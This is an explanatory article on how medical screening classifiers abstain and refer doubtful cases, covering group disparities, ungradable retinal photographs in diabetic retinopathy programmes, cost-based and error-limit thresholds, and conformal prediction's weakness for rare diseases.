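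Abstaining on the least confident predictions did not always reduce error on film ratings. Doku measured confidence by the number of earlier ratings available, and let a model abstain on the predictions with the fewest. This worked when some users or films were new. When the model had to predict later ratings from earlier ones, the typical error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points as abstention rose to 10%, then climbed to 1.035 at 25%, worse than with no abstention. Doku attributes this to the count of past ratings, which measures missing data but not changing tastes. An ensemble of five models did better, reaching an error of 1.001 at 25% abstention, with one small reversal along the way.

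Doku's single-author preprint uses film ratings, which are very different from mammograms, but the distinction probably carries over. A classifier that is confident because it has seen thousands of similar images can stay confident after a clinic changes its camera settings, even though those images are no longer a good guide.

For screening, developers would have to run the same test separately on diseased people, with sensitivity in place of accuracy. The classifier in the rare-disease example above fails this test because it would have found 21 of the 55 diseased people it abstains on (38%), but finds only 9 of the 45 for whom it gives an answer (20%). Abstention still raises its overall accuracy, so a test on everyone together would not reveal the problem.

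### Comparing rules at the same coverage

Comparisons between abstention rules need equal coverage, as defibrillators show. These devices must decide whether a heart rhythm needs a shock, and chest compressions disturb the signal. According to *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel*, one commercial system gives no decision in about 30% of analyses, and its published performance is calculated only on the rest. The study's own software abstains on only 1% to 1.5% of recordings at the milder of two levels of disturbance.

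The study's own comparison holds coverage fixed across abstention rules. In its software, one network classifies a recording as "shock" or "no shock", and the software abstains unless a second network gives the same answer. The researchers trained the second network on a mix of rhythms that favours the first network's answer, so a different result means the evidence for that answer is weak. With compressions as the only disturbance, at the milder level, this two-network rule was wrong on 2.82% of answered recordings, compared with 2.94% for a rule that abstained on scores closest to the decision threshold and 3.30% for one that abstained on probabilities closest to 0.5.

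The last rule probably did worst because the decision threshold was 0.70, so a band around 0.5 covers many cases well below the threshold and misses some just above it. Such a band is also in the wrong place for rare diseases, for the same reason.

The two-network rule leads in all twelve test conditions, but they all use the same 464 people, so the twelve results are not independent. The error rates also combine missed dangerous rhythms with unnecessary shocks, so they don't show which rule misses fewer dangerous rhythms.

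### Groups that abstention helps less

A classifier's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy for some patients, even when it is a good guide for most. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* on five datasets, including one of 156,848 chest X-rays used to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Doctors often drain the fluid through a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to recognize the tube instead of the fluid. To study this shortcut, the researchers selected training images so that the presence of a tube or other support device matched the presence of fluid in 90% of them.

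The classifier did worst on patients with fluid but no device, who accounted for 5,467 of the 112,100 training images. These patients matter most in practice because their condition may be undiagnosed and untreated. Everyone in the group has the disease, so the classifier's accuracy on them is its sensitivity for that group. As the classifier abstained more, its average accuracy rose, but its accuracy on this group rose a little and then fell.

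Jones and colleagues explain the pattern using the margin, which equals the classifier's confidence if its answer is right and minus its confidence if its answer is wrong. Abstention removes the cases with margins closest to zero, both correct and wrong. This leaves a tail of confident correct answers and a tail of confident errors, and the effect on a group depends on which tail is larger. The table shows three hypothetical groups whose margins follow bell curves of equal width. The classifier abstains on every case whose margin is within one standard deviation of zero.

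| Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy on answered cases | Share of cases answered |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93% | 47% |
| 60% | 68% | 33% |
| 40% | 32% | 33% |

Abstention raises accuracy most in the group that was already most accurate, and lowers it in the group that started below 50%. Jones and colleagues prove that this 50% turning point holds for a broad family of symmetrical margin distributions, including the bell curve. The theorem does not cover the X-ray patients without a device, who started above 50%, because their margins were skewed towards confident errors.

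Abstention can widen a disparity even when every group improves. In a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, halving the coverage raised accuracy in the worst group from 65% to 75% and in the next-worst from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. The researchers also calculated that the worst groups would have done considerably better than they did under the real classifiers if the same numbers of right and wrong answers had been distributed among the groups at random.

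These networks are several years old, and the researchers deliberately strengthened the shortcut in the X-ray data, so the effect could be a different size in current products. The same mechanism can operate whenever a classifier is often confident and wrong about a group of patients.

Other groups have the opposite problem, because the classifier abstains on them too often. In *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello (2026) point out that a model tends to be less confident about kinds of people that are rare in its training data. A classifier with a confidence threshold therefore abstains on them more often. In the Adult dataset, a standard collection of US census records, O'Neill and Costello grouped people who were identical on every recorded variable. Of the non-white people, 37% were in groups of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of the white people. These are not medical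 data, but screening classifiers could also abstain more often on patients from a small minority, who would then face more referrals and longer waits for a result.

An unequal abstention rate could be deliberate. Rabanser's thesis shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty so that it abstains on certain people while its accuracy stays high. The proposed defence includes auditing whether the model's reported confidence matches how often it is right.

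### Remedies for unequal abstention

Jones and colleagues propose making the groups more equal before adding abstention. They retrained their classifiers with group DRO, which minimizes the average loss in the worst-performing group. Accuracy in the worst groups then rose steadily as the classifiers abstained more, although a small gap remained on the X-rays. The method requires a group label for every training image, so someone has to notice the chest tubes before training. Developers also cannot give each of these groups its own threshold in the clinic, because a patient's group depends on whether they have the disease, which is unknown at screening.

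O'Neill and Costello propose a classifier that instead abstains only when the data rule out both answers. For example, if exactly 50 of 100 people with identical records have a condition, calling all of them positive or all of them negative would be wrong for half. The classifier makes a prediction for a small group if evidence from the larger groups its members belong to supports one. On three datasets it was more accurate than the standard models, but this counts only the groups for which it made a prediction. The paper is still under review. The method works on tables of categories, and medical images don't sort into groups of identical people, so it could not directly replace an image classifier.

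*Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (Casacuberta and Kanade, NeurIPS 2025), a theoretical paper, offers a stronger guarantee. Developers choose groups in advance, which may overlap, such as women, people over 70 and patients at one clinic. The method produces a classifier that is accurate when it answers and that abstains in each group at most slightly more often than the best abstaining classifier for that group from a fixed family of models. The guarantee is weak if that family is weak. Abstention rates can also still differ between groups, because even the best classifier for a group will abstain more if that group's images are harder to assess.

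The method starts from a model whose predicted probabilities are right on average, both overall and within each named group. Casacuberta and Kanade weight each group's error by the group's share of the population, so the guarantee is weak for small groups. With a tolerance of 0.001, the predictions for a group that makes up 2% of the population can be off by 5 percentage points on average. If the disease affects 1% of people, that error is five times the disease's frequency. They tested their algorithms only on synthetic data.

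Any of these remedies would need to be tested on real patients, which takes very large samples when the disease is rare. If a group makes up 2% of the population and 1% of its members have the disease, a programme would have to screen about 500,000 people to see 100 cases in that group. Screening 10,000 people would find about two, too few to tell whether confident misses are more common in that group than elsewhere.

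## What happens when an image is too poor to read?

In screening for diabetic retinopathy, patients whose photographs come out badly are the most likely to go without an answer. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors grade it as mild, moderate, severe or proliferative, the stage at which fragile new vessels grow. Diabetes can also cause macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. Screening programmes usually send patients to an eye specialist if they have macular oedema or at least moderate retinopathy.

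The camera photographs the retina through the pupil, and the software abstains if the picture fails its quality check. A human reader often can't get more from a blurred photograph than the software can, so referral here usually means the patient has to go to a clinic for an examination.

### Whose photographs fail

A cataract clouds the lens and blocks some light from reaching the retina, while a small pupil lets too little light in. Both become more common with age and years of diabetes. Retinopathy does too, so people whose photographs are unreadable tend to be at higher risk of it than the average patient.

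Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested a widely used American program on 875 patients in a German diabetes hospital, without using drops to widen their pupils. Staff could not get a full set of photographs from 92 patients (10.5%), and the software rejected the photographs of another 228 (26.1%). Among people with pupils narrower than 3 mm, only 32% got an answer. When a cataract obscured the right eye, the software rejected 61% of patients' photographs. Patients who got an answer were 46 on average, and those whose photographs the software rejected were 61.

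Photography also failed more often in patients with severe disease. Of 63 patients with severe retinopathy in the left eye, 37% had no full set of photographs, more than three times the rate for the whole hospital. Hunfeld and colleagues looked at each factor separately, so it remains unclear whether the retinopathy itself made the eyes harder to photograph or whether the cause was these patients' smaller pupils and cloudier lenses.

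The pattern also appears outside hospitals. *UK Biobank retinal imaging grading* found that, among volunteers in a large British health study, those with an ungradable photograph or scan were older, had more illnesses, lived in more deprived areas, and were more likely to be male and non-White.

### How much disease the failed photographs hide

People whose images are too poor to read may not have much more disease than others, even if their risk is higher. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) compared IDx-DR with expert grading of separate photographs, which specialist photographers took with better equipment. For 33 people, the software rejected its photographs but the experts could grade theirs. Ten of the 33 (30%) had more than mild retinopathy or macular oedema, compared with 198 of the 819 people (24%) who got an answer from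 the software. With only 33 people, that difference could easily be due to chance.

*Prevalence of diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema* reports on a larger group, using medical records from a US programme for American Indians and Alaska Natives. Of 799 patients who had a dilated eye examination within a year of an ungradable photograph, 0.6% had severe retinopathy, 2.6% had proliferative retinopathy and 2.9% had macular oedema. These rates of sight-threatening disease were not substantially higher than among other patients. Milder retinopathy may have been more common, but the records gave no stage for 24% of the group.

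*Diabetic retinopathy at diagnosis of type 2 diabetes in Scotland* reports that 3,567 people with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes had ungradable photographs at their first screening. At the next screening, 1,013 of them, more than a quarter, had ungradable photographs again. Among those whose photographs could now be graded, 356 (14%) had retinopathy, though some of it may have developed between the two screenings.

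An ungradable photograph therefore looks like a weak sign of disease at most, but it doesn't suggest that the patient is healthy. A programme that drops these patients will probably miss a share of the disease cases at least as large as the share of patients it drops.

### A strict quality check

ARDA (automated retinal disease assessment), Google's retinal software, has screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. For *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025), American eye doctors regraded one photograph from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites, with three doctors per photograph. ARDA had classified 947 of the photographs (20.9%) as ungradable for retinopathy, compared with 596 (13.1%) for the doctors.

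The developers deliberately made the image-quality check strict so that the disease-grading software gets clear pictures. ARDA abstained more often on older patients, with a rate of 32.5% for those over 60 and 14.9% for the rest. It rejected 947 photographs and graded 674 as showing moderate or worse retinopathy, so poor images must account for a large part of the eye hospitals' referrals.

For gradable photographs, ARDA's reported sensitivity for severe or proliferative retinopathy is 97.0%, with a specificity of 96.4%. The doctors found 146 patients with disease this advanced. ARDA labelled 257 photographs severe or proliferative, and 50.7% of those labels were right, so it correctly identified at most about 130 of the 146. It graded 4 others as moderate, which implies that it gave no answer on at least 12 more. Its automated sensitivity was therefore about 89% at most.

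All 146 patients were still referred, because the programme refers people with an ungradable eye as well as those with moderate retinopathy. Brant and colleagues therefore report a "clinically important miss rate" of 0%. That rate counts referrals, so it would not rise if a referred patient never reached the eye hospital. It also excludes the 596 people whose photographs the doctors themselves could not read. If severe disease was as common among them as among the others, about 22 had it.

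### When software accepts poor photographs

A lenient quality check causes fewer referrals, but it can turn an unreadable photograph into a negative result. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) tested another company's software at a community health centre in Moga, a district of Punjab in northern India. Staff photographed 686 eyes of 343 people with diabetes. Human graders found 50 of the eyes ungradable, including 21 with cataracts. The software rejected only 4 of the 50 and gave a result for the other 46. The graders saw only the same photographs, so nobody knows how many of those 46 eyes were diseased.

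The Moga software also missed a lot of disease in photographs that people could read. The published table gives a sensitivity of 99.6% and a specificity of 64.7% for any retinopathy, but the two figures appear to be swapped. The software found retinopathy in 124 eyes and the graders found it in 189, so its sensitivity cannot have been above 66%. Its sensitivity for macular oedema was 26.5%. A stricter quality check would not have prevented these misses, because the graders assessed only eyes with readable photographs.

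A Danish study gives better evidence of whether poor images hide disease, because its patients later had new photographs taken at an eye clinic, with dilated pupils. For *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* (2026), Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues gave cameras to ten general practices. Their software, RetinaLyze, is an older type that detects only red spots on the retina. It can reject a photograph for poor quality but rejected none, whereas two human checkers judged 18.6% ungradable. The table covers the 336 photographs the researchers could compare with the clinic's results.

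| Human quality check | Photographs with retinopathy | Found by the software | Photographs without retinopathy | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 15 | 12 | 259 | 29 |
| Ungradable | 4 | 2 | 58 | 2 |
| All | 19 | 14 | 317 | 31 |

Sensitivity was 73.7% for all the photographs and 80.0% for the readable ones. The software classified 15% of the readable photographs as positive but only 6% of the unreadable ones, although retinopathy was about equally common in both. Blur probably hides the red spots of retinopathy, so the software classifies diseased retinas as healthy.

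If the software had abstained on all 62 ungradable photographs and nobody had followed them up, it would have found 12 of the 19 cases instead of 14. If an eye clinic had then found all four cases among those photographs, the total would have been 16. Follow-up would therefore have to find half of these four cases to match the original 14. Four cases are far too few to estimate that threshold precisely, but a clinic does not have to find much of the disease to match a program that does little better than guess on poor images.

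Staff were also partly responsible for image quality. They were trained to judge photographs and retake bad ones, but they had also heard that the software would catch poor images, and a few relied on it entirely. The camera showed each picture for two seconds, and staff had to reopen it to look again. Krogh and colleagues also cite a Chinese study in which the software failed to flag 15.8% of poor images, so the problem isn't limited to one product.

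### Counting people without a readable photograph

The IDx-DR trial published enough detail to calculate its sensitivity with and without the 33 people whose photographs the software rejected.

| Treatment of the 33 people | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 556 of 621 (89.5%) |
| Count them as positive, because all go for an examination | 183 of 208 (88.0%) | 556 of 644 (86.3%) |
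| Count them as negative, because nobody follows them up | 173 of 208 (83.2%) | 579 of 644 (89.9%) |

The trial's published sensitivity, 87.2%, is a statistically adjusted version of the first row. The target was to exceed 85%, and the software would have missed it if all 33 people had gone home without follow-up. Intention to diagnose would take the lowest figure in each column. Abràmoff and colleagues also give a worst-case sensitivity of 80.7%, but it concerns 40 other people, who had no complete expert grading, and assumes that the software was wrong about all of them.

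Based partly on these results, the US Food and Drug Administration authorized IDx-DR in 2018 as the first diagnostic AI that works without a doctor's review. Such software is now used in routine care. IDx-DR's maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. A competitor, EyeArt, received clearance in 2020.

The choice of method made little difference in the trial because only 4% of people had ungradable photographs, but it matters much more when many are ungradable. In the German hospital, over a third of patients got no result from IDx-DR. The software found 94.4% of severe retinopathy cases among patients who got a result, but its sensitivity was lower when Hunfeld and colleagues included those who didn't. Its grade exactly matched the eye doctor's in 54.2% of patients with a result, but in only 34.2% of all patients a doctor examined.

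Sam, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera*, screened adults in the general outpatient department of a hospital in Monrovia, Liberia. Most had no known diabetes. The software found 10 of 11 people with moderate or worse retinopathy, a sensitivity of 90.9%. That figure excludes 159 people with no gradable eye and 232 whom staff could not photograph adequately, mostly because of dense cataracts. These 391 people greatly outnumber the 11 cases and make up a quarter of the 1,589 adults enrolled.

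The eye clinic later found that one person with an ungradable photograph had retinopathy that needed referral. If that person is counted as missed, the software found 10 of 12 cases, or 83%. Other people with ungradable photographs probably had it too. Of the 80 people who knew they had diabetes, 28 had no gradable eye, and 8 of the remaining 52 had moderate or worse retinopathy. At the same rate, about 4 of the 28 would have it, and the software would have found 10 of 15 cases, or 67%. With so few cases, none of these percentages is precise, and the published one has a confidence interval from 59% to 100%.

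Studies also differ in how they define and count ungradable photographs. *Clinical validation of a smartphone-based retinal camera for diabetic retinopathy screening* includes ungradable images in its definition of referable disease, so a patient with a healthy retina can count as a case if a cataract blurs the photograph. In *Implementation and sustainment of a statewide telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening network*, a photograph is ungradable only if it shows no disease and much of the macula, the central part of the retina, is too unclear to rule disease out. A blurred photograph that shows a bleed therefore counts as positive, which removes some of the most obvious disease from the ungradable group. Rates from programmes with such different rules are hard to compare.

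### Retake, dilate or refer

Retaking a photograph adds a few minutes and some discomfort for the patient. The flash makes the pupil shrink, so the Danish practices waited at least 20 seconds between pictures. *Diabetic retinopathy screenings in West Virginia* reports that patients sat in dark rooms to widen their pupils naturally, and that the number of attempts depended on the staff's judgement and on how many the patient would tolerate.

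Retakes, practice and better working conditions can often produce a readable image. In the IDx-DR trial, 64.7% of participants completed the set of four photographs at the first attempt and others needed up to five retries, but 96.1% eventually got a result. The German study allowed no retakes after a rejection and no pupil-dilating drops, and 63.4% of patients got a result. These stricter rules probably explain only part of the gap, because the study's patients were in a diabetes hospital and may also have been harder to photograph. One medical student in the study had 46.9% of patients' photographs rejected on the first day, none on the fourth, and 18.8% after 196 days without practice. In Moga, uncontrolled lighting and power problems at first left 26% of images ungradable. Dark rooms and sturdier equipment reduced that share to 4.4%.

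Small pupils can also make images ungradable, and eye drops that dilate them help. Piyasena, Yip and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, photographed 700 people in Sri Lanka with a hand-held camera before and after giving them drops. The share with at least one ungradable eye fell from 43.4% to 12.8%. Two physicians graded the photographs without software, and the researchers counted ungradable ones as positive. One physician's sensitivity for moderate or worse retinopathy rose only from 86.8% to 88.7%, but specificity rose from 71.7% to 94.9%. The main benefit was far fewer referrals of healthy people.

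The drops blur vision and make the eyes sensitive to light for some hours, so patients shouldn't drive home. Rarely, they also set off acute angle-closure glaucoma, a sudden rise in pressure inside the eye that needs urgent treatment. Hunfeld and colleagues avoided drops because a screening site may have no eye doctor at hand to treat this, though they cite a Dutch study in which it happened to only 2 of 6,760 people. UK programmes give everyone the drops despite these drawbacks. *Ethnic Variations in the Prevalence of Diabetic Retinopathy in People with Diabetes* describes dilation as part of the annual screening there, with a direct examination of the eye if photography proves too difficult. The IDx-DR trial gave drops only when undilated photographs failed, and 23.6% of participants needed them.

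In Sri Lanka, a specialist with a microscope could not see the retina in 37 eyes because of advanced cataracts, even after dilation. These patients need an eye clinic however the software handles their images.

Referral takes more of a patient's time than the other options. In the Thai clinics that Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied for *A human-centered evaluation of a deep learning system deployed in clinics* (2020), a patient whose photograph was rejected might have to make an extra journey. The Indian sites that use ARDA take up to three photographs of each eye and, if all of them fail, dilate the pupils. This spares some patients a referral, but ARDA still gave no result for one in five photographs in the 2025 evaluation.

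Many people who are referred don't go. Of 64 people whom the Moga centre referred, the researchers could confirm that only 9 sought care, and 5 of those went to places without eye services. The most common reason for not going was the harvest. An immediate result may help. In a Rwandan trial included in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025), 51.5% of patients attended follow-up when software took part in the grading, compared with 39.6% when human graders worked alone. But people told only that their photograph failed may feel less urgency than people told that it showed disease.

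In Liberia, 739 people received a referral, some because their photograph had failed and others because staff had noticed another eye problem. The eye clinic examined 218 of them and found 88 with cataracts and 35 with glaucoma, so the visit was often worthwhile even for people without retinopathy. The other 521 did not complete an examination.

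## How should the abstention thresholds be set?

ARDA's developers chose a strict image check and accepted more referrals as a result. A classifier that abstains on doubtful scores requires two such choices, how low a score must be for a negative answer and how high for a positive one. A programme can assign a penalty to each outcome and choose the thresholds with the lowest total penalty, or it can set a limit on each kind of error and abstain as little as those limits allow.

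### Putting a cost on each outcome

Chow's 1970 rule compares the expected costs of the possible answers for each person and picks the cheapest. Suppose a missed case costs 100, a false alarm 2 and a referral 1. (Only the ratios matter, so the unit could be money or anything else.) Suppose also that the human reader never makes a mistake. If p is the probability that a person has the disease, the average costs are:

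- Negative answer: 100 × p, since it does harm only if the person is diseased
- Positive answer: 2 × (1 − p), since it does harm only if the person is healthy
- Referral: 1, whoever the person is

A negative answer has a lower expected loss than a referral when 100 × p is less than 1, which means p is below 1%. A positive answer has a lower expected loss than a referral when 2 × (1 − p) is less than 1, which means p is above 50%. The classifier should therefore return "negative" below 1%, return "positive" above 50%, and abstain in between.

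If the classifier had to answer every case, it would switch from negative to positive at a disease probability of 2/102, or about 2%. At that probability, either answer has an expected loss of 1.96, and at any other probability one of them has a lower expected loss. Referral is therefore never worthwhile if its loss exceeds 1.96.

The rule needs probabilities that are accurate around 1%, which is hard to check. If the classifier gives 1,000 people a 1% probability of disease and developers find that 10 of them have it, the true rate could still be from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

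### When the reader makes mistakes

Now suppose the reader has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 95%. A referral then costs 1 plus the average cost of the reader's own errors:

Cost of referral = 1 + 0.15 × 100 × p + 0.05 × 2 × (1 − p) = 1.1 + 14.9 × p

The cost of abstaining equals the cost of a negative answer at p = 1.1/85.1, or 1.3%, and the cost of a positive answer at p = 0.9/16.9, or 5.3%. The abstention band therefore shrinks from 1%–50% to 1.3%–5.3%.

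The lower abstention threshold rises only slightly. For someone with a 1% probability of disease, a perfect reader prevents an average loss of 1, which equals the loss from the referral itself. The fallible reader prevents only 0.85 and adds about 0.1 through false alarms, so referring this person now increases the average loss.

The reader's misses matter much more at the upper threshold. Someone with a 50% probability of disease who gets a positive answer goes straight for further tests, and the possible false alarm costs 1 on average. If the case goes to the reader first, there is a 7.5% chance that the person has the disease and the reader misses it, which costs 7.5 on average. Sending a case to the reader makes sense only when disease is unlikely enough that the saving from fewer false alarms outweighs the expected cost of these misses.

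The table uses the two bell curves from the earlier example, with 100 diseased people among 10,000, to show what happens if a programme ignores the reader's mistakes. Its counts are averages, so some are not whole numbers.

| Rule | Cases referred | Diseased people missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never abstain, one threshold at 2% | 0 | 15.5 | 602 | 2,750 |
| Abstain from 1% to 50%, perfect reader | 1,039 | 10.0 | 10 | 2,060 |
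| Abstain from 1% to 50%, fallible reader | 1,039 | 18.9 | 59 | 3,050 |
| Abstain from 1.3% to 5.3%, fallible reader | 588 | 14.2 | 281 | 2,570 |

With the fallible reader, the wide band is worse than never abstaining. It refers 60 diseased people to the reader, who misses 9 of them, and the classifier would have flagged most of the 60 if it had not abstained. The narrow band refers about half as many cases and misses fewer diseased people, but it leaves more false alarms.

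If the reader's specificity stays at 95%, the band disappears once sensitivity falls to 56%. The band also narrows, to between about 1.4% and 3.6%, if one in ten referred people never gets a reading. The calculation assumes that the reader is equally accurate at every score.

### How much depends on the assumed costs

A laboratory can measure a reader's sensitivity, but how much worse a missed cancer is than an extra reading is partly a value judgement. Changing the weight given to either one alone moves the abstention band a long way.

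| Miss | False alarm | Referral | Band with a perfect reader | Band with the fallible reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 1 | 1%–50% | 1.3%–5.3% |
| 200 | 2 | 1 | 0.5%–50% | 0.6%–2.8% |
| 50 | 2 | 1 | 2%–50% | 2.6%–9.6% |
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 1%–80% | 1.5%–19% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5%–75% | 0.7%–8.3% |
| 100 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5%–25% | 1.9%–2.4% |

With the fallible reader, raising the penalty for referral from 1 to 1.5 almost eliminates the range in which the classifier should abstain. Above about 1.57, it should never abstain.

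In *Selective prediction for extracting unstructured clinical data*, Swaminathan, Lopez and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers to find facts in doctors' notes, such as whether a patient had depression, and varied the penalties for a false positive, a false negative and an abstention. Depending on those penalties, the depression classifiers abstained on between 0% and 97% of the notes. Abstention changed the total penalty by between −58% and +9%, so it made the total worse under some assumptions. A classifier for glioblastoma, a brain tumour, abstained on 43% of notes, which raised its specificity from 79% to 96% but its sensitivity only from 94% to 96%.

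These were older text models, so we can infer little about screening images from their percentages. But anyone who reports an abstention rate from a cost-based rule should also report the costs, because another hospital could justify different costs and get a very different rate from the same classifier.

### Limits on each kind of error

Programmes often find it easier to say how many missed cases they can tolerate than how much harm a missed case does. Lei (2014) proposed a method that starts from such limits, and Kalan and colleagues extended it to neural networks. The programme sets one limit for the share of diseased people called negative and another for the share of healthy people called positive. The method searches for the thresholds that meet both limits with the fewest abstentions.

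*Learning Confidence Sets using Support Vector Machines* (2018) illustrates the idea with two bell curves. If both limits are 5%, the lower threshold is the score that 5% of diseased people fall below, and the upper threshold is the score that 5% of healthy people exceed. Any score between the two is plausible for both groups, so the classifier abstains there.

If the error limits are loose, the thresholds can cross and leave scores that fit neither group. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016) shows this in an example with error limits of 20%, 10% and 5%. At 20%, some cases fit no group. At 10%, fewer do, and some cases fit more than one group. At 5%, every case fits at least one group, and even more cases fit more than one.

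With the bell curves from the cost example and a 5% limit on false alarms, a stricter limit on misses quickly becomes expensive.

| Limit on misses | Abstention rate |
|---|---|
| 10% of diseased people | 5% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 1% | 35% |

Setting a limit still requires a judgement about how bad a missed case is compared with a referral. At a limit of 2%, someone who scores exactly at the lower threshold has a 0.14% probability of disease. Referring such people finds one case in about 700 readings, so the limit implies that a missed case is roughly 700 times as bad as a referral, compared with 100 times in the cost example. A programme can calculate the ratio for any proposed limit and ask whether it would have chosen that ratio. The next section covers breast screening studies that have measured the trade-off on real mammograms.

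Kalan and colleagues tested their method on data about 310 patients, 210 of them with a spinal disorder, using a 5% limit on each type of error. Lei's original method abstained on 35% of patients, and the two new versions on 31% and 26%. The version with the fewest abstentions averaged 5.4% on one type of error, slightly over the limit. Each run had only 93 test patients, and the error rates varied by 3 to 4 percentage points between runs.

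Some excess over the limits is unavoidable when a method learns its thresholds from data. Kalan and colleagues prove that a fixed rule can be forced to abstain far more than necessary if it has to stay strictly within both limits, so they allow a small margin above each. The margin for misses roughly halves when the data include four times as many diseased people, regardless of the number of healthy people.

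### Which diseased people count

A limit of "2% missed" can mean 2% of all diseased people or 2% of only those who get an answer. Kalan and colleagues use the first definition, which includes diseased people on whom the classifier abstains. Hanczar and Dougherty (2008), whose work they discuss, use the second. In the earlier programme with 3,000 abstentions, the classifier gave a negative answer to 2 diseased people, which is 2% of all 100 diseased people but 3.3% of the 60 who got an answer. The programme would therefore meet a 3% limit only under the first definition.

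The first definition fits a programme that wants to know how many diseased people will go home without a human reading. However, a classifier that abstains on every diseased person meets the limit perfectly without detecting disease in anyone.

The second definition makes it harder for a classifier to look good by abstaining, but it doesn't work for rule-out triage, where the software's only answer is "negative". Every diseased person who gets an answer is missed, so the miss rate among answered cases is 100% whether the software clears 1 diseased person or 50. The limit for rule-out triage therefore has to apply to misses as a share of all diseased people.

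### How conformal prediction works

Real scores rarely follow a bell curve. Conformal prediction sets thresholds from labelled cases without assuming any particular shape for the score distribution. It gives a set of labels instead of a single label, and the set is mathematically guaranteed to contain the true label with a chosen probability. The usual version works as follows for a target of 90%.

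1. Developers train the classifier on one part of their labelled data and keep another part, the calibration set, separate. Suppose the calibration set has 99 people.
2. For each of the 99, they calculate 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. A diseased person to whom the classifier gave a 30% probability of disease gets a value of 0.70, and a high value means a poor fit.
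3. They sort the values and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff. In general, for an allowed error rate α and n people, the position is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new person, they keep every label whose value is no higher than the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.70, they keep each label to which the classifier gives at least 30%.

At this cutoff, a person with a 10% probability of disease gets only the label "healthy", so the classifier answers "negative". A person with a 40% probability gets both labels, so it abstains. With a lower cutoff, a person can also get neither label, which may mean the case is unlike the others.

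The guarantee comes from ranking the new person's value alongside those of the 99. If the new person comes from the same population, their value is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling among the first 90, in which case the true label is in the set. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, which will give both labels more often.

### Why a 90% guarantee can fail the sick

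The 90% is an average over everyone screened. In conformal prediction papers, "coverage" means this average, not the share of cases a classifier answers. In a programme with 100 diseased people among 10,000, the guarantee would still hold if the prediction sets contained the true label for 9,000 healthy people and for none of the diseased people.

Something similar happened in a test on drug data. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov, 2026) applied conformal prediction to models that predict the properties of chemical compounds. One task was to predict which of 2,039 compounds can pass from the blood into the brain; 479 cannot. With a 90% target, the prediction sets contained the true label for 90.2% of all compounds, but the rate was 98.1% for compounds that can pass and only 64.8% for those that cannot. On a second dataset, where 112 of 1,480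 compounds had failed clinical trials because they were toxic, the sets contained the true label for 4.2% of the toxic compounds.

In the blood–brain task, the usual summary figures did not reveal how poorly the model handled the rare kind of compound. The model gave a single answer for 95% of all compounds and was right on 89.7% of those. But of every 100 compounds of the rare kind, it labelled about 49 correctly, got 35 confidently wrong and abstained on 16. Many of the confident errors involved compounds with very ordinary structures. Among 13 rare-kind compounds built on a plain benzene ring, the model was confidently wrong about 9. A screening classifier might make the same kind of error on a faint lesion in an otherwise normal retina.

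Arithmetic explains why rarity makes the shortfall so large:

Shortfall in the rare group = (common share ÷ rare share) × surplus in the common group

In the blood–brain data, the common class is 3.26 times as frequent as the rare class and is 8.1 points above the target. The formula therefore gives a shortfall of 26 points for the rare class, close to the measured 25. At a prevalence of 1%, healthy people outnumber diseased people 99 to 1, so if the figure for healthy people is just 0.9 points above a 90% target, the figure for diseased people falls to about 1%.

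The remedy is to calibrate each group separately, setting one cutoff from the diseased people in the calibration set and another from the healthy people. Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov found that this raised the figure for the rare kind from 64.8% to 90.3% in the blood–brain task and from 4.2% to 94.6% in the toxicity task. The model also abstained far more, giving both labels to at least three-quarters of compounds in the toxicity task. Their preprint covers only four datasets, none of them medical images, but the formula applies to any test for something rare.

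With two labels, calibrating each one separately is a practical way to set Lei's limits. A 98% guarantee for diseased people means that the classifier clears at most 2% of them on average. The classifier doesn't necessarily find the other 98%, because a set with both labels also counts as a success.

### What the newer methods promise

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction*, combined separate calibration with costs, setting the cost of a missed case at ten times that of a false alarm. They used 15 tabular datasets, including one on calcium deposits seen on mammograms, again with a target of 90%.

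| Method | True label included, rare group | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 30.5% | 12.5% |
| Separate cutoffs | 92.2% | 38.3% |
| Separate cutoffs with cost control | 97.7% | 71.9% |

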